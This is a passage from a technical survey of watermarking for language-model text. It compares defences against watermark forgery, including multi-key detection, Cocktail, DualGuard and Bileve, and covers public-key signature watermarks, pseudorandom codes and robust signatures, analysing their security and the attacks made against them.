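where n and n′ are the numbers of tokens. If the suspicious text is genuine, Z should follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about 2.6 in either direction has a probability of 1%. Suppose the correlations differ by 0.18. With two texts of 500 tokens, Z is about 2.8, which only just passes. With 1,000 tokens each, it is about 4.0.

The table gives the share of forgeries that the test caught at a false positive rate of about 1%. The provider's model was Llama-2-7B with green-red watermarks.

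| Attack | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, h = 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting, h = 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Counting, h = 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained imitator, h = 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained imitator, h = 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

A provider may therefore need more than 2,000 words for a reliable answer. With only 200 tokens and a different set of prompts, the same test caught between 3% and 25% of the forgeries. The provider can join several short texts, as Gloaguen and colleagues did in their longer tests, but it has to know that they came from the same source, which is difficult if the forger publishes each text under a different name.

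Honest editing did not raise the test's false positive rate, even when human writing made up 20% of a text or a program had paraphrased all of it. Giving the forger nine times as much training text only lowered the share of 1,000-token forgeries caught from 94% to 87%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The method also extends to Gumbel-max, where it caught about 90% of 500-token forgeries, although the false positive rate was 2% instead of the intended 1%.

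Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is correct for long texts if a token's colour is independent of its score. The proof covers a version of the test that takes less compute and doesn't generate a new continuation. For that version, the independence assumption held only for h = 3. For the main version, they assume a normal distribution and check it experimentally. They don't prove that the test detects any given share of forgeries.

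They also did not try the test against a forger who knows about it, and they suggest that one who learns the colours adaptively might escape detection. De-mark may make this possible, because it can probe whichever context the forged text needs next, however rare. The method also does not work on Unigram, because a forger can learn its single split completely and leave no gaps to detect.

### Accepting a text only if exactly one key matches

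Aremu and colleagues detect forgeries by using several keys. The provider watermarks each response with just one of r keys, chosen at random. The detector tries every key and accepts the text as genuine only if exactly one matches. A forger who learns from responses watermarked with different keys learns a mixture of the watermarks, so the forged text tends to match several keys.

Suppose a forged text matches each key with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of exactly one match is then

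r p (1 − p)^(r−1).

A forgery succeeds only if it matches exactly one of the provider's r keys. A weak forgery tends to match none and a strong one too many, so the forger does best when the text matches each key with probability p = 1/r. The success rate is then (1 − 1/r)^(r−1), which is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and never falls below about 37%, however many keys the provider uses. This maximum is too high by cryptographic standards, but it doesn't rise as the forger collects more responses.

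In one test, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters used SelfHash, and the forger ran the counting attack with Mistral-7B. A forgery counted as successful if the detector accepted it and language models judged it harmful. The detector's overall false positive rate was 1%. The table compares the new rule with a detector that accepts a text if any key matches.

| Keys | Any key may match | Exactly one must match | Theoretical limit for the stricter rule |
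|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 35% | 44% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% | 42% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% | 40% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% | 39% |

The rule worked even better against a trained imitator. With four keys, the imitator's success rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another. The detector missed only 3% of genuine watermarked texts with four keys, compared with none with one key.

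The limit is proved, but its assumptions don't always hold. When the provider's model was Mistral-7B with two keys, the counting attack succeeded 53% of the time against SelfHash and 56% against Unigram, above the 50% limit. Some of the excess may be chance, because the test used only 100 requests, repeated with five random seeds, but the matches were probably also not independent. Aremu and colleagues state that the limit is conditional and that they did not establish independence for forged texts.

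They tested attackers who know about the defence and try to sort the collected responses by key. The first attacker received labels showing which of four keys had produced each response. After training a classifier on 500 labelled responses per key, this attacker sorted new responses with 77% accuracy and forged successfully 59% of the time. With 5,000 per key, the accuracy rose to 92% but the forgery success rate rose only to 65%, perhaps because the remaining sorting errors mixed in responses from other keys.

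The second test is more worrying because a real attacker wouldn't have these labels. This attacker grouped unlabelled responses by the words they favoured and learned from the largest group. With 5,000 responses per key (20,000 in total, fewer than the original counting attack used), success reached 62% against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. When the attacker didn't know which scheme the provider used, success against SelfHash fell to 1% or less, but against Unigram it was still 55% to 62%. A provider that uses this defence should therefore avoid Unigram and not assume it can keep its scheme secret.

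The rule does give the provider a warning, because a match with several keys suggests tampering. In the first of the imitator tests with four keys, about 48% of attempts were harmful texts that matched more than one key. If attempts are independent, a forger who publishes five has a 96% chance that at least one will be a harmful text that matches several keys. But an honest user who combines passages from several responses can trigger the same warning. With four keys, passages from two responses have different keys three times out of four. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend treating a match with several keys as a reason for human review.

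The rule doesn't stop piggyback forgery, because a lightly edited response still matches its single key. Aremu and colleagues found that the rule made paraphrasing no more effective, but they did not test the averaging attack that Pang and colleagues used against schemes with several keys.

### Pairing a robust watermark with a fragile one

Zhou and colleagues proposed Bileve in 2024 to expose piggyback forgery. It combines a statistical watermark that survives edits with a digital signature that edits invalidate. It signs the first part of a response and hides the signature in the choice of the words that follow.

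Feng and colleagues, who propose a competing scheme called Cocktail, ran Bileve's published code and found that the signature failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts. Bileve signs the sequence of tokens, but a reader receives only the text, and splitting it into tokens again can give a different sequence. When Feng and colleagues gave the detector the original tokens, every signature was valid. They also found that the signature covered only the first 44 tokens, while the next 512 carried the signature but were unprotected.

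Hiding an exact signature also damaged the writing. Bileve's text had a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Cocktail, because Bileve forces a choice of token even where the model has only one good option. Checking one text took 144 seconds. These figures come from a competitor's test with the default settings and one small model, so tuning might improve some of them. The mismatch between tokens and text is less likely to be a result of the test setup, because it follows from what Bileve signs.

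### DualGuard and harmful edits

In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to recognise harmful edits without reacting to harmless ones. They train a neural network to turn the meaning of the preceding text into two sets of word preferences, which they call the standard and adversarial watermarks. The training makes the two nearly identical for benign text and very different for malicious text. As the language model writes, the software compares the two watermarks at regular intervals. It uses the standard one while they are similar and switches to the adversarial one when they diverge.

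The detector makes the same comparison on a suspicious text. If the two watermarks diverge, the text probably contains something malicious, and the detector then tries to identify its source. If the model wrote the malicious passage itself, it would have used the adversarial watermark, so the words should match that watermark. If someone altered a benign response, the original words carry the standard watermark and should match the adversarial one less well. A provider could use this difference to tell its own model's failures from a forger's additions.

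The evidence for DualGuard is experimental. In a test on news articles with OPT-1.3B, its AUC for detecting piggyback forgeries was 0.93, while the standard green-red scheme's was 0.51, close to chance. DualGuard's AUC for detecting the watermark after paraphrasing was 0.97, slightly below the green-red scheme's 0.99. At a false positive rate of 5%, DualGuard caught only 35% of the forgeries. At 10%, it caught 82%, but that false positive rate is far too high to support an accusation.

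The design also depends on the network recognising malicious content. A false statement in calm, factual language could be as harmful as a toxic one but much harder to recognise. If someone changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a medicine leaflet, the new sentence resembles many harmless ones, and the two watermarks may not diverge at all.

### Cocktail and exact edits

Cocktail embeds a robust watermark and a fragile one in every token, without assessing the text's content. It uses tournament sampling with two keys and divides the 30 rounds between the two watermarks. The robust watermark depends on the candidate token and the one before it, while the fragile watermark depends on the candidate and all the text before it. Changing one word therefore scrambles the fragile watermark from that point to the end.

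The detector computes one z-score for the robust watermark and another for the fragile one. If both are high, the text is intact. If only the robust score is high, the text came from the model but someone has changed it. If the robust score is low, the detector reports no watermark, whatever the fragile score is.

To avoid Bileve's problem, Cocktail computes the watermarks from the text a reader sees. It first removes invisible characters, ignores differences in capitals and spacing, and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones. Otherwise, an attacker could break a watermark without visibly changing the text. In one test, Feng and colleagues swapped 30% of the eligible characters for lookalikes. Without the clean-up, the detector recognised only 33.6% of the texts as watermarked and reported all of those as altered. With it, the detector recognised every text as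 watermarked and wrongly reported 1% as altered.

Across two models and two sets of prompts, Cocktail detected 89.5% to 100% of altered texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best scheme with a single watermark detected at most 23.1%. The provider can adjust the balance between the robust and fragile watermarks by changing how many rounds each receives. On news articles with a Llama model, moving from equal shares to four robust rounds for each fragile one raised detection after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4%, but lowered detection of reversed sentiment from 99.4% to 97.2%. Perplexity stayed within the range of the other schemes.

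These tests were easier for the defence than a careful forgery would be. In one, a program replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random. At 5%, a 300-token text has 15 changes, and the first falls around token 19 on average and destroys nearly all of the fragile watermark. In the other, a language model reversed the text's sentiment by changing 5% to 30% of the words. The piggyback forgeries by Pang and colleagues changed fewer than three words.

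A forger who knows how Cocktail works would make the change near the end of the text. Suppose an intact text has a fragile score of 9 and the detector requires 6. A change halfway through leaves a score of about 4.5, so the detector reports the change. A change nine-tenths of the way through leaves about 8.1, so the text passes as intact, even if its last sentence now gives the opposite advice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits to the final tokens damage only the end of the fragile watermark. They suggest scoring the last part separately, but leave this to future work.

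Ordinary use can also break the fragile watermark. If someone quotes a response from its second paragraph onwards, the text before each token differs from the original, so the detector should report the quotation as altered although every word is genuine. The provider can use results from SynthID-Text to prove that Cocktail preserves the model's distribution, but can only measure how often it catches altered texts.

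Feng and colleagues argue that Cocktail also limits stealing. An attacker could learn the robust watermark, because its short context gives no more protection than earlier schemes had, but could hardly learn one that depends on the whole preceding text. They did not test this. Even if they are right, stealing the robust watermark alone would harm the provider. The attacker could write a new text with it, and the detector would report that the provider's model wrote the text and someone later changed it.

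## Putting a digital signature into the text

The defences in the last section all rely on the provider to check for a watermark. Fairoze and colleagues let anyone check by hiding a digital signature in the text's wording, so copying the text also copies the signature. They released their scheme in 2023 and published the final version in 2025.

### Hiding one bit in a block of text

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, although the same text always gives the same bits. To hide a 1 using a hash function that returns a single bit, the provider has the model write a block of a few tokens and hashes it. If the result is 0, the provider discards the block and has the model write another from the same point, until one hashes to 1. This method, called rejection sampling, takes two tries per bit on average. Anyone who knows the hash function and where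 the blocks start can read the bits back.

Throwing away half the blocks sounds as if it must distort the model's writing, but it doesn't if the hidden bits are random. Suppose that the blocks that hash to 1 have a total probability of one half, and that block x is one of them, with probability p(x). The provider can write x only when the bit to hide is 1, which is half the time, and x then comes up with probability p(x)/½. Overall, x has probability

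½ × p(x)/½ = p(x),

the same as without the watermark. The argument needs hidden bits that look random and a hash that splits the likely blocks about evenly.

### From the first block to the hidden signature

The provider creates a private and a public signature key, along with a random string that it publishes with the public key. This string goes into every hash below (the formulas leave it out), so people who don't have it can't compute the hashes. The provider then follows these steps:

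1. It lets the model write a first block of ℓ tokens, t, in the ordinary way.
2. It hashes the block with a function H₁ and signs the hash with the private key, which gives the signature σ = Sign(H₁(t)).
3. It applies an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so that a reader can recover σ even if a few bits come out wrong.
4. It masks the result. A second function, H₂, turns the first block into a random-looking string of the same length, and the provider flips every bit of the encoded signature where that string has a 1. The outcome is c = H₂(t) ⊕ Encode(σ).
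5. It hides c in the text that follows, β bits at a time. The model rewrites each later block of ℓ tokens until the block's hash under a third function, H₃, gives the next β bits of c.

In a long text the provider repeats the whole procedure, and any remainder too short for another signature stays unmarked.

The published paper is inconsistent about steps 2 and 4. In the caption of its main diagram, the provider signs the output of H₂ and masks with H₁, but the formula in the same caption and the algorithm use H₁ for signing and H₂ for masking, as above. The detector matches the algorithm, so the caption's wording is evidently a mistake.

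Error correction makes the mask necessary. The scheme uses BLS signatures, a short kind named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, which look random to anyone without the public key. The 2023 version by Fairoze and colleagues had no mask and relied on this property alone. An error-correcting code adds bits that follow a pattern, so the result no longer looks random. For instance, a code that repeated every bit three times would produce groups of three identical bits. The mask hides the pattern, and a reader can remove the mask because the first block is in the text.

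The input to H₃ includes the current block, all earlier blocks since the first one, and the bits already hidden, so changing one block also changes what every later block encodes.

### Checking a text with the public key

The detector takes the first ℓ tokens of a text as the candidate signed block and hashes the blocks after it to recover c. It then uses H₂ to remove the mask, corrects any errors, and checks the signature against H₁(t) with the public key. If the signature is valid, the detector flags the text. If not, it moves the starting point forward one token and tries again. Detection does not require the model, the prompt or the private key.

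Unlike a green-red detector, a signature check needs no threshold, because the random bits extracted from unmarked text have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature. But the check fails even when 95% of the mark is present, whereas the evidence from a statistical watermark builds up with each token.

In their software, Fairoze and colleagues count characters instead of tokens, which avoids the mismatch that later broke Bileve's signatures.

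### How much text a signature takes

Hiding 300 bits at four tokens per bit takes 1,200 tokens of text, or about 900 words. At two tries per bit, the model has to generate about 2,400 tokens to produce those 1,200.

More generally, hiding λ bits takes λ/β blocks of length ℓ. A block has to match β bits at once, which takes 2^β tries on average, so the model writes about

2^β × (λ/β) × ℓ

characters in all. The experiments hid 328 bits, or 360 with error correction. The table applies the formula to 328 bits and adds the approximate lengths that Fairoze and colleagues report.

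| Characters per block (ℓ) | Bits per block (β) | Characters kept | Characters written in all | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5,248 | 10,496 | 1,000 tokens |
| 16 | 2 | 2,624 | 10,496 | 1,000 tokens |
| 32 | 2 | 5,248 | 20,992 | 2,000 tokens |

The reported lengths are approximate. Hiding two bits per block instead of one should halve the length of the text, yet the paper reports about 1,000 tokens for both 16-character settings. The length in the 2023 version fits the formula exactly. That version hid a 768-bit signature at four bits per ten-token block, which takes 192 blocks. Adding the first block brings the text to 1,930 tokens.

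A provider can shorten the mark by encoding more bits in each block, but the number of tries per block grows exponentially with the number of bits. With 16-character blocks that each carry four bits, the mark would shrink to 1,312 characters, or about 330 tokens, and the model would write 16 blocks for each one it kept. With eight bits per block, the mark would fit into about 160 tokens, but each block would take 256 tries, which is more computing than any provider is likely to use for an ordinary answer.

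Even with unlimited computing power, a signature needs a minimum length of text, because each hidden bit uses up one bit of the text's entropy. The 2023 version reports average entropy of 3.5 bits per token for OPT-1.3B and 3.8 for Llama-2-7B, so a 328-bit signature needs at least about 90 tokens from models like these. Current chat models probably have less entropy per token, which would raise the minimum.

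### What the experiments measured

Fairoze and colleagues prompted models, mainly Mistral-7B, with the openings of news articles and had GPT-4 Turbo rate 250 continuations per setting from 0 to 100. Average scores were between 27 and 40 for every method, including unmarked text, and no method was clearly better than the others. This is weak support for the claim that the mark does not affect quality, because the scores varied so widely that a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

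In running-time tests, generating text without a watermark was fastest. The signature scheme took about half as long as an undetectable secret-key scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which was slow mainly because it converts the model's vocabulary into single bits. Running several tries at once would speed up the signature scheme, but the tests didn't do this.

Checking a text for the signature took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme. Part of the difference is that the test supplied the signature's starting point, which a reader wouldn't have when checking a passage inside a longer document. A document of 10,000 characters has about 7,400 possible starting points for the shortest mark in the table. If each takes 0.01 seconds to check, the search would take a little over a minute, which is still quick enough for most purposes.

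Fairoze and colleagues give no detection rate, arguing that detection follows from the construction and doesn't need testing. Their proof covers unedited text with enough entropy, but a measured rate would have shown how often real text has enough. Their software also stopped the model from ending its text before the signature was complete. A provider can't do that when a customer asks for two paragraphs, and most answers of that length couldn't hold a signature. By comparison, the green-red detector identified over 98% of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens.

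### Predictable passages

The proof that the text keeps its ordinary distribution assumes that every block of ℓ tokens has a min-entropy of at least α bits. This means that no single block has a probability above 2^−α. A random hash function then very probably splits the blocks so evenly that the share hashing to 1 differs from one half by less than

½ √α × 2^(−α/2).

The experiments use 16-character blocks, which are much too short for this bound to give real protection. Each block is about four tokens, or some 15 bits at the averages above. With α = 15, the share could be off by about one percentage point in every block, and there are hundreds of blocks. To bring that difference below one in a million, α must be at least 44. That takes about 12 tokens per block and, at one bit per block, about 3,900 tokens per signature. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a block's min-entropy is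 lower than its average entropy and many tokens have almost no entropy.

After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the next token is almost certainly "Rex". Suppose that one continuation has a probability of 99%. Half the time, it will hash to the wrong bit. Only about half of the remaining 1% then hashes to the right one, so the provider needs about 200 tries and ends up with an odd sentence. At temperature zero, the model would write the same block on every try and never produce the right bit.

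The error-correcting code deals with predictable passages. After a set number of failed tries, the provider keeps the block whose hash comes closest and leaves the wrong bits for the reader to correct. In the tests, each signature could include two such blocks, which required 32 extra bits, or about 10% more text. On half of the ten prompts, this clearly reduced the very long running times that occur when the software gets stuck. But after two such blocks, the software has to keep trying, and a long quotation, a legal formula or a stretch of computer code could easily contain more than two predictable blocks.

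The printed algorithm also has a flaw that would defeat the error correction. When it leaves a wrong bit in the text, it still uses the intended bit in later hashes, while the detector uses the bit it reads from the text. From then on, their hashes differ and the detector reads random bits. The provider can easily fix this by using the bits that the text actually encodes, and the released software may already do so. The published tests of error correction report running times but not whether the detector found the watermark, so they don't show whether the software has this flaw.

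### Why nobody can forge a mark from nothing

An attacker forges the watermark if, given the public key and many watermarked outputs, they produce a flagged text that shares no run of ℓ tokens with any of those outputs. The proof of unforgeability shows that anyone who could do this could also forge the underlying signature.

Someone without the private key could use this attacker to break the signature scheme. The standard definition of security lets them ask the key's owner to sign messages of their choice. Whenever the attacker asks for a watermarked text, this person writes one by following the steps above and has the owner sign the hash of each first block. The attacker can't tell the result from the provider's own output. When the attacker hands over the forgery, this person runs the public detector on it and extracts a first block and a valid signature.

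That first block appears in none of the earlier outputs, so the owner never signed its hash, unless two different blocks have the same hash, which has negligible probability. The attacker therefore has a valid signature on a new message. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can forge BLS signatures in this way, which would also rule out an efficient attacker of this kind.

This is a much stronger guarantee than any in the last section because it holds regardless of how much text the attacker collects, what model they train or how cleverly they probe the provider. Attackers stole the green-red rule for a few tens of dollars by counting words, but counting words doesn't help them find a private signature key.

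### Only the first block is signed

The guarantee is narrow because a forger only has to copy ℓ tokens, which was 16 or 32 characters in the experiments.

Suppose a watermarked medicine leaflet begins "Do not take this medicine during pregnancy". With ℓ = 16, the signed block is "Do not take this". A forger keeps those 16 characters and reads the hidden string c from the rest of the leaflet, as any reader can. The forger then has their own language model continue from the signed block with whatever advice they like, and rejects blocks until the hashes spell out c again. All three hash functions are public, so this takes no more work than it took the provider. The forged leaflet carries a valid signature, although the provider's model wrote only its first four words.

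Fairoze and colleagues discuss a simpler form of this attack, in which the forger replaces single blocks and leaves the others alone. They feed all the earlier blocks into H₃ to make such replacements harder. But a forger who rewrites the text in order from the second block onwards can compute each hash along the way, so the chain hardly slows them down. The attack is consistent with the proof, because the forged text shares a run of ℓ tokens with a genuine one, but it contradicts the paper's remark that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens, at least for the block lengths in the tests.

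This is a bigger problem for assigning blame than piggyback forgery, which can change only a few words. At the tested settings, a valid signature proves little more than that the provider's model once wrote a particular half-sentence.

A longer first block would help, and Fairoze and colleagues say that a provider can adapt the scheme to any required overlap. If the provider signed the first 1,000 tokens and hid the signature in the next 1,000, a forger would have to leave the first half unchanged. The forger could still rewrite the second half, so readers would have to know which half the signature covers. The mark would also take twice as much text.

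The signature also doesn't cover anything before or after the marked stretch. A person can paste a genuine passage into the middle of a fraudulent report, and the detector will flag the report. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for their public-key watermark in *DHMark*, describing a match as evidence that a text contains marked material, not as proof that the whole document is genuine. The signature detector could at least show readers where the signed block is, because it has to find the block to check it.

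### One edit is enough to remove the mark

The proof of robustness requires an unchanged run of text twice as long as a complete mark, which is about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, at the most compact setting.

Changing one letter in the first block makes the signature invalid. Changing one in a later block changes the hashes from there on, so the mark survives only if the change falls within the last few blocks. Adding or deleting a letter also shifts the boundaries between blocks. A report of 5,000 tokens would hold about five marks. Five misprints, one in each, could remove them all, and ordinary copy editing would do the same. By contrast, the 200-token green-red text from earlier could have about 16 words swapped and still be detected.

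Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a stronger error-correcting code would help the watermark survive edits, so that a code able to correct errors in 10% of the bits would tolerate the replacement of 10% of the words. That can't work while each hash depends on all the earlier blocks, because a single replaced word makes about half of the later bits wrong. Even without that dependence, replacing 10% of the words would make more than 10% of the bits wrong. If each block has four tokens and someone replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, about 34% of the blocks change. With one bit per block, half of the changed blocks still give the right bit by chance, which leaves about 17% of the bits wrong. The first block would also have to remain unchanged, because the signature is valid only for that block's exact hash.

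In their later paper on images, Fairoze and colleagues sign a numerical description of the content instead of an exact block, so that small changes needn't invalidate the signature. For text, they recommend their scheme only for long outputs where nobody is trying to remove the mark. This might suit a company that publishes long reports and wants readers to be able to confirm their origin. The company could also attach an ordinary signature to each file, which would cover every word and take almost no effort. The hidden signature is better only when someone copies several pages of the text exactly, without the signed file.

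## Public verification that survives edits

A single edit can defeat the first signature scheme by scrambling the hidden signature or by changing the signed text, since the signature is valid only for the exact words the provider signed. Researchers have worked on these problems separately, developing pseudorandom codes that keep a hidden message readable after many edits and robust signatures that stay valid when the signed text changes a little.

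### Codes that look random

Error-correcting codes add a pattern that would reveal a watermark, so Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes to hide that pattern. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes these as error-correcting codes whose encoded strings (codewords) must also look uniformly random to anyone with limited computing power. Someone with the decoding key can still recognise a codeword after some of its bits change.

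To use such a code, the provider treats text as a string of bits, for example 16 for each token. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. The software takes the next bit of a codeword and draws the text's bit with probability

p + min(p, 1 − p) if the codeword's bit is 1, and p − min(p, 1 − p) if it is 0.

Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so averaged over both codeword values, the text's bit is 1 with probability p and the text keeps its ordinary distribution. When p = 0.5, the text copies the codeword. When p = 0.9, the text's bit is always 1 if the codeword's bit is 1, but if the codeword's bit is 0, the text's bit still has an 80% chance of being 1, so the two agree only 60% of the time. The code has to correct these mismatches as well as any edits.

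The provider uses a new codeword for each response, or several in a row for a long one. Repeated queries therefore don't expose a fixed list of random numbers, and the watermark is undetectable in the strict sense.

### Building the code from noisy equations

Suppose someone hides a string of bits and reveals only equations such as "the first, fourth and ninth bits add up to 1", where 1 + 1 counts as 0. With enough equations, anyone can find the string by adding them together to eliminate unknowns. But if 5% of the answers are wrong, the errors compound, and a sum of 50 equations is wrong 49.7% of the time. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient method can even tell such noisy answers from random bits.

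Christ and Gunn use the noisy answers as codewords. A codeword is

c = Gu ⊕ z ⊕ e,

where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit, again with 1 + 1 = 0. G is a fixed table of equations, u is a new random string for each codeword, and e is random noise. The pad z is a fixed random string. Without it, some simple strings, such as all zeros, would always pass the detector.

If G were completely random, even the provider couldn't recognise a codeword. The provider therefore first chooses r secret checks, each a set of t positions, and then picks G at random from the tables that make the bits in every set add up to 0. The detector removes z from a text and counts the failed checks. About half fail in unrelated text, so the detector flags a text if fewer than (½ − r^(−1/4)) × r fail.

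With 10,000 checks of four positions each and 5% noise, the threshold is 4,000 failed checks. Unrelated text fails about 5,000, while an unedited codeword fails about 1,720. An editor who flips bits at random would have to flip nearly 13% of them to reach the threshold.

A real code needs more than four positions per check. The proof requires a codeword of at least about 10,100 bits for 10,000 checks, and a string of that length has only about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four positions, so a determined attacker could search them all for the secret ones. With ten positions per check there are about 3 × 10³³ sets, but a single flipped bit is then more likely to affect any given check, and the detector works only if less than 3% of the bits are flipped. Longer codewords restore the tolerance by allowing more checks. Christ and Gunn prove that a code with long enough codewords can survive any fixed share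 of flipped bits below one half.

The secret checks also mean that G isn't a purely random table, so LPN alone isn't enough to prove the code secure. Christ and Gunn offer two solutions. In one, the strings u are so short (roughly log² n bits for a codeword of n bits) that G is almost exactly random, but LPN then has to be hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time. The other uses longer strings and adds the planted XOR assumption, that nobody can efficiently tell whether a table contains a hidden check. This assumption is less well established. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that it was false for the parameters in an earlier version of the paper, so Christ and Gunn changed them.

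### How much editing the code survives

The proof covers random substitutions in any passage with enough entropy. The watermark is harder to detect in predictable text. If each bit's more likely value had a 90% probability, the text would agree with its codeword 60% of the time, and a four-position check would hold only 50.08% of the time. Distinguishing that from the 50% expected by chance, with a z-score of 4, would take about six million checks.

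Deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. Christ and Gunn encode each bit of the codeword as the majority value of a block of random bits. In a block of 101 bits, the numbers of ones and zeros typically differ by around ten, so losing a few bits usually leaves the majority unchanged. But this makes the marked text about a hundred times longer. The proof also assumes that the text has high entropy and doesn't repeat words too often.

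This addition defeats a trick that removes most earlier watermarks. A user asks the model to put an emoji after randomly chosen words and then deletes the emojis, which breaks up the runs of tokens that a hash-based detector needs. Christ and Gunn know of no way to protect hash-based schemes against this trick when the emojis are placed at random.

All of these guarantees hold only if the errors don't depend on the key. They cover careless copying, but not an attacker who studies marked texts and tests edits on the detector. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) handles such attackers with codes that remain decodable even if the attacker can request codewords and query the decoder. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, by Lin, Shahabi and Song, these codes tolerate any fixed error rate below one quarter, under a stronger version of the LPN assumption.

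### Reading and writing with the same secret

Christ and Gunn's code has a public-key form, in which anyone who knows the public key, G and z, can make codewords, but only someone who knows the secret checks can recognise them. This is useful for receiving hidden messages from strangers, but a publicly detectable watermark needs a public key for detection and a secret key for writing.

If the secret checks were published, anyone could use ordinary linear algebra to find strings that satisfy them all, add the pad and write a text that follows the result. The robust detector, like the green-red scheme, is therefore safe from forgery only while its key stays secret.

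For public use, Christ and Gunn add a second function, AttrText, which checks a digital signature. After each block of text, the provider signs everything the model has written so far and uses a pseudorandom code to hide the signature in the next block. AttrText decodes the signature and compares it with the preceding text. If the signature is valid, AttrText returns the exact passage the provider signed.

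AttrText is deliberately not robust to edits. Christ and Gunn want a robust detector for questions such as whether a student used a model at all, where light editing shouldn't matter. For questions of blame, they see robustness as a flaw because it allows piggyback forgery, so the two kinds of question need separate functions.

A forger can attack the first signature scheme by keeping the signed half-sentence and rewriting the rest. Returning the signed passage limits this attack. The forger can still copy the first block and hide its signature in a block of their own, but the reader will see that the signature covers only the first block.

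The AttrText signature covers a response from its first word, so the published algorithm rejects a quotation that starts in the second paragraph, even if every word is genuine. The public key also contains the code's secret key, which readers need to extract the signature. Once the provider publishes that key, anyone can write codewords that the robust detector will accept, so a match from that detector no longer shows who wrote a text.

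### Three codewords make a fourth

It might seem that nobody could forge a watermark that they can't even detect. But a forger can produce new codewords without being able to recognise one, as a short calculation from Christ and Gunn's construction shows. Take three codewords, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and add them bit by bit:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃ = G(u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃) ⊕ z ⊕ (e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊕ e₃).

Two of the three copies of z cancel and one remains, so the sum has the same form as a codeword but with more noise. If each codeword has 5% noise, the sum has about 13.6%.

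For example, a six-bit code might have three secret checks, which require bits 1, 2 and 4 to add up to 0, and likewise bits 2, 3 and 5, and bits 1, 3 and 6. The strings 100101, 010110 and 111000 satisfy all three. With the pad 001110 and no noise, the corresponding codewords are 101011, 011000 and 110110, and their sum is 000101. The detector removes the pad from this sum and gets 001011, which also satisfies all three checks. The forger has made a valid codeword that differs from each of the originals in four of its six bits, without knowing the checks, the table or the pad.

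Adding only two codewords doesn't work, because the two copies of the pad cancel each other. The first two codewords add up to 110011. The detector still removes the pad and gets 111101, which fails two of the three checks.

In the larger example with four positions per check, the sum of three codewords fails about 3,600 of the 10,000 checks, so the detector accepts it. With ten positions per check, it fails about 4,800 and the detector rejects it. A forger who works from real text has more noise to deal with, because each of the three texts is only a noisy copy of its codeword, and the forger's own text will be too. A detector that tolerates few errors might therefore reject the forgery, but one that tolerates more so that it can survive heavy editing would be more likely to accept it.

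This is consistent with undetectability, which places no limit on forgery. Ideal pseudorandom codes rule out the attack because their decoder must reject any string that is far from every codeword issued so far. But Lin, Shahabi and Song point out that even these codes don't guarantee an unforgeable watermark. When a text matches its codeword poorly, another text can be close to the codeword but far from anything the model wrote.

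### A signature that tolerates edits

Lin, Shahabi and Song rely on the signature instead of the code to protect against forgery. They start with a property-preserving hash, which compresses a text but still lets anyone tell from two hashes whether the original texts were close. An ordinary cryptographic hash can't do this, since changing one letter produces an unrelated result. The comparison has to stay correct even if an attacker who knows the hash function chose both texts.

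For example, a three-bit hash can locate a single changed bit in a seven-bit string. The positions are numbered from 1 to 7 in binary, and the hash is the sum of the positions that hold a 1, again with 1 + 1 = 0. The string 1011001 has ones in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its hash is 001. If someone changes the fifth bit, the hash becomes 100. The two hashes add up to 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the changed bit.

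This toy hash works only for a single change. If someone flipped bits 2 and 7 instead, the hashes would again differ by 101 and point to the wrong bit. Real constructions use stronger error-correcting codes and add an ordinary hash of the whole string, which lets the verifier confirm that the repaired string is the original.

A robust signature consists of the property-preserving hash of a text and an ordinary digital signature on that hash. To check an edited text, the verifier confirms that the ordinary signature on the hash is valid and then compares the hash with the edited text. If both parts are secure, a forger can neither present a new hash or signature, which would require forging the ordinary signature, nor reuse a genuine signature on a text far from the original, which would require fooling the property-preserving hash.

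The verifier can also use the same hash to find and reverse the changed bits, which restores the original text and lets a reader see what a piggyback forger altered. Lin, Shahabi and Song prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance allows this recovery. The verifier flips bits of the edited text one by one until the text is just within the permitted distance of the original, then tests each bit by flipping it individually. If the text stays within the limit, that bit differed from the original before the flip.

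### Carrying the signature in the next block

A robust signature is still a separate string, so it has to travel in the text. For this, Lin, Shahabi and Song use block steganography, a method for hiding a message in a block of n bits so that it can survive edits to the block. The provider generates text as follows:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The provider computes a robust signature of that block.
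3. The model writes the next block, with the signature hidden in it.
4. The provider signs the new block and continues in the same way to the end of the response.

The detector looks at every stretch of 2n bits in a text. It extracts a signature from the second half and checks it against the first half.

Their main theorem applies to any language model and any closeness rule for which both parts exist. The detector flags every text that contains two consecutive blocks that are each close to the corresponding blocks of a genuine output. It flags only texts that contain at least one block close to a block of a genuine output. Both statements hold against any efficient attacker, except with negligible probability.

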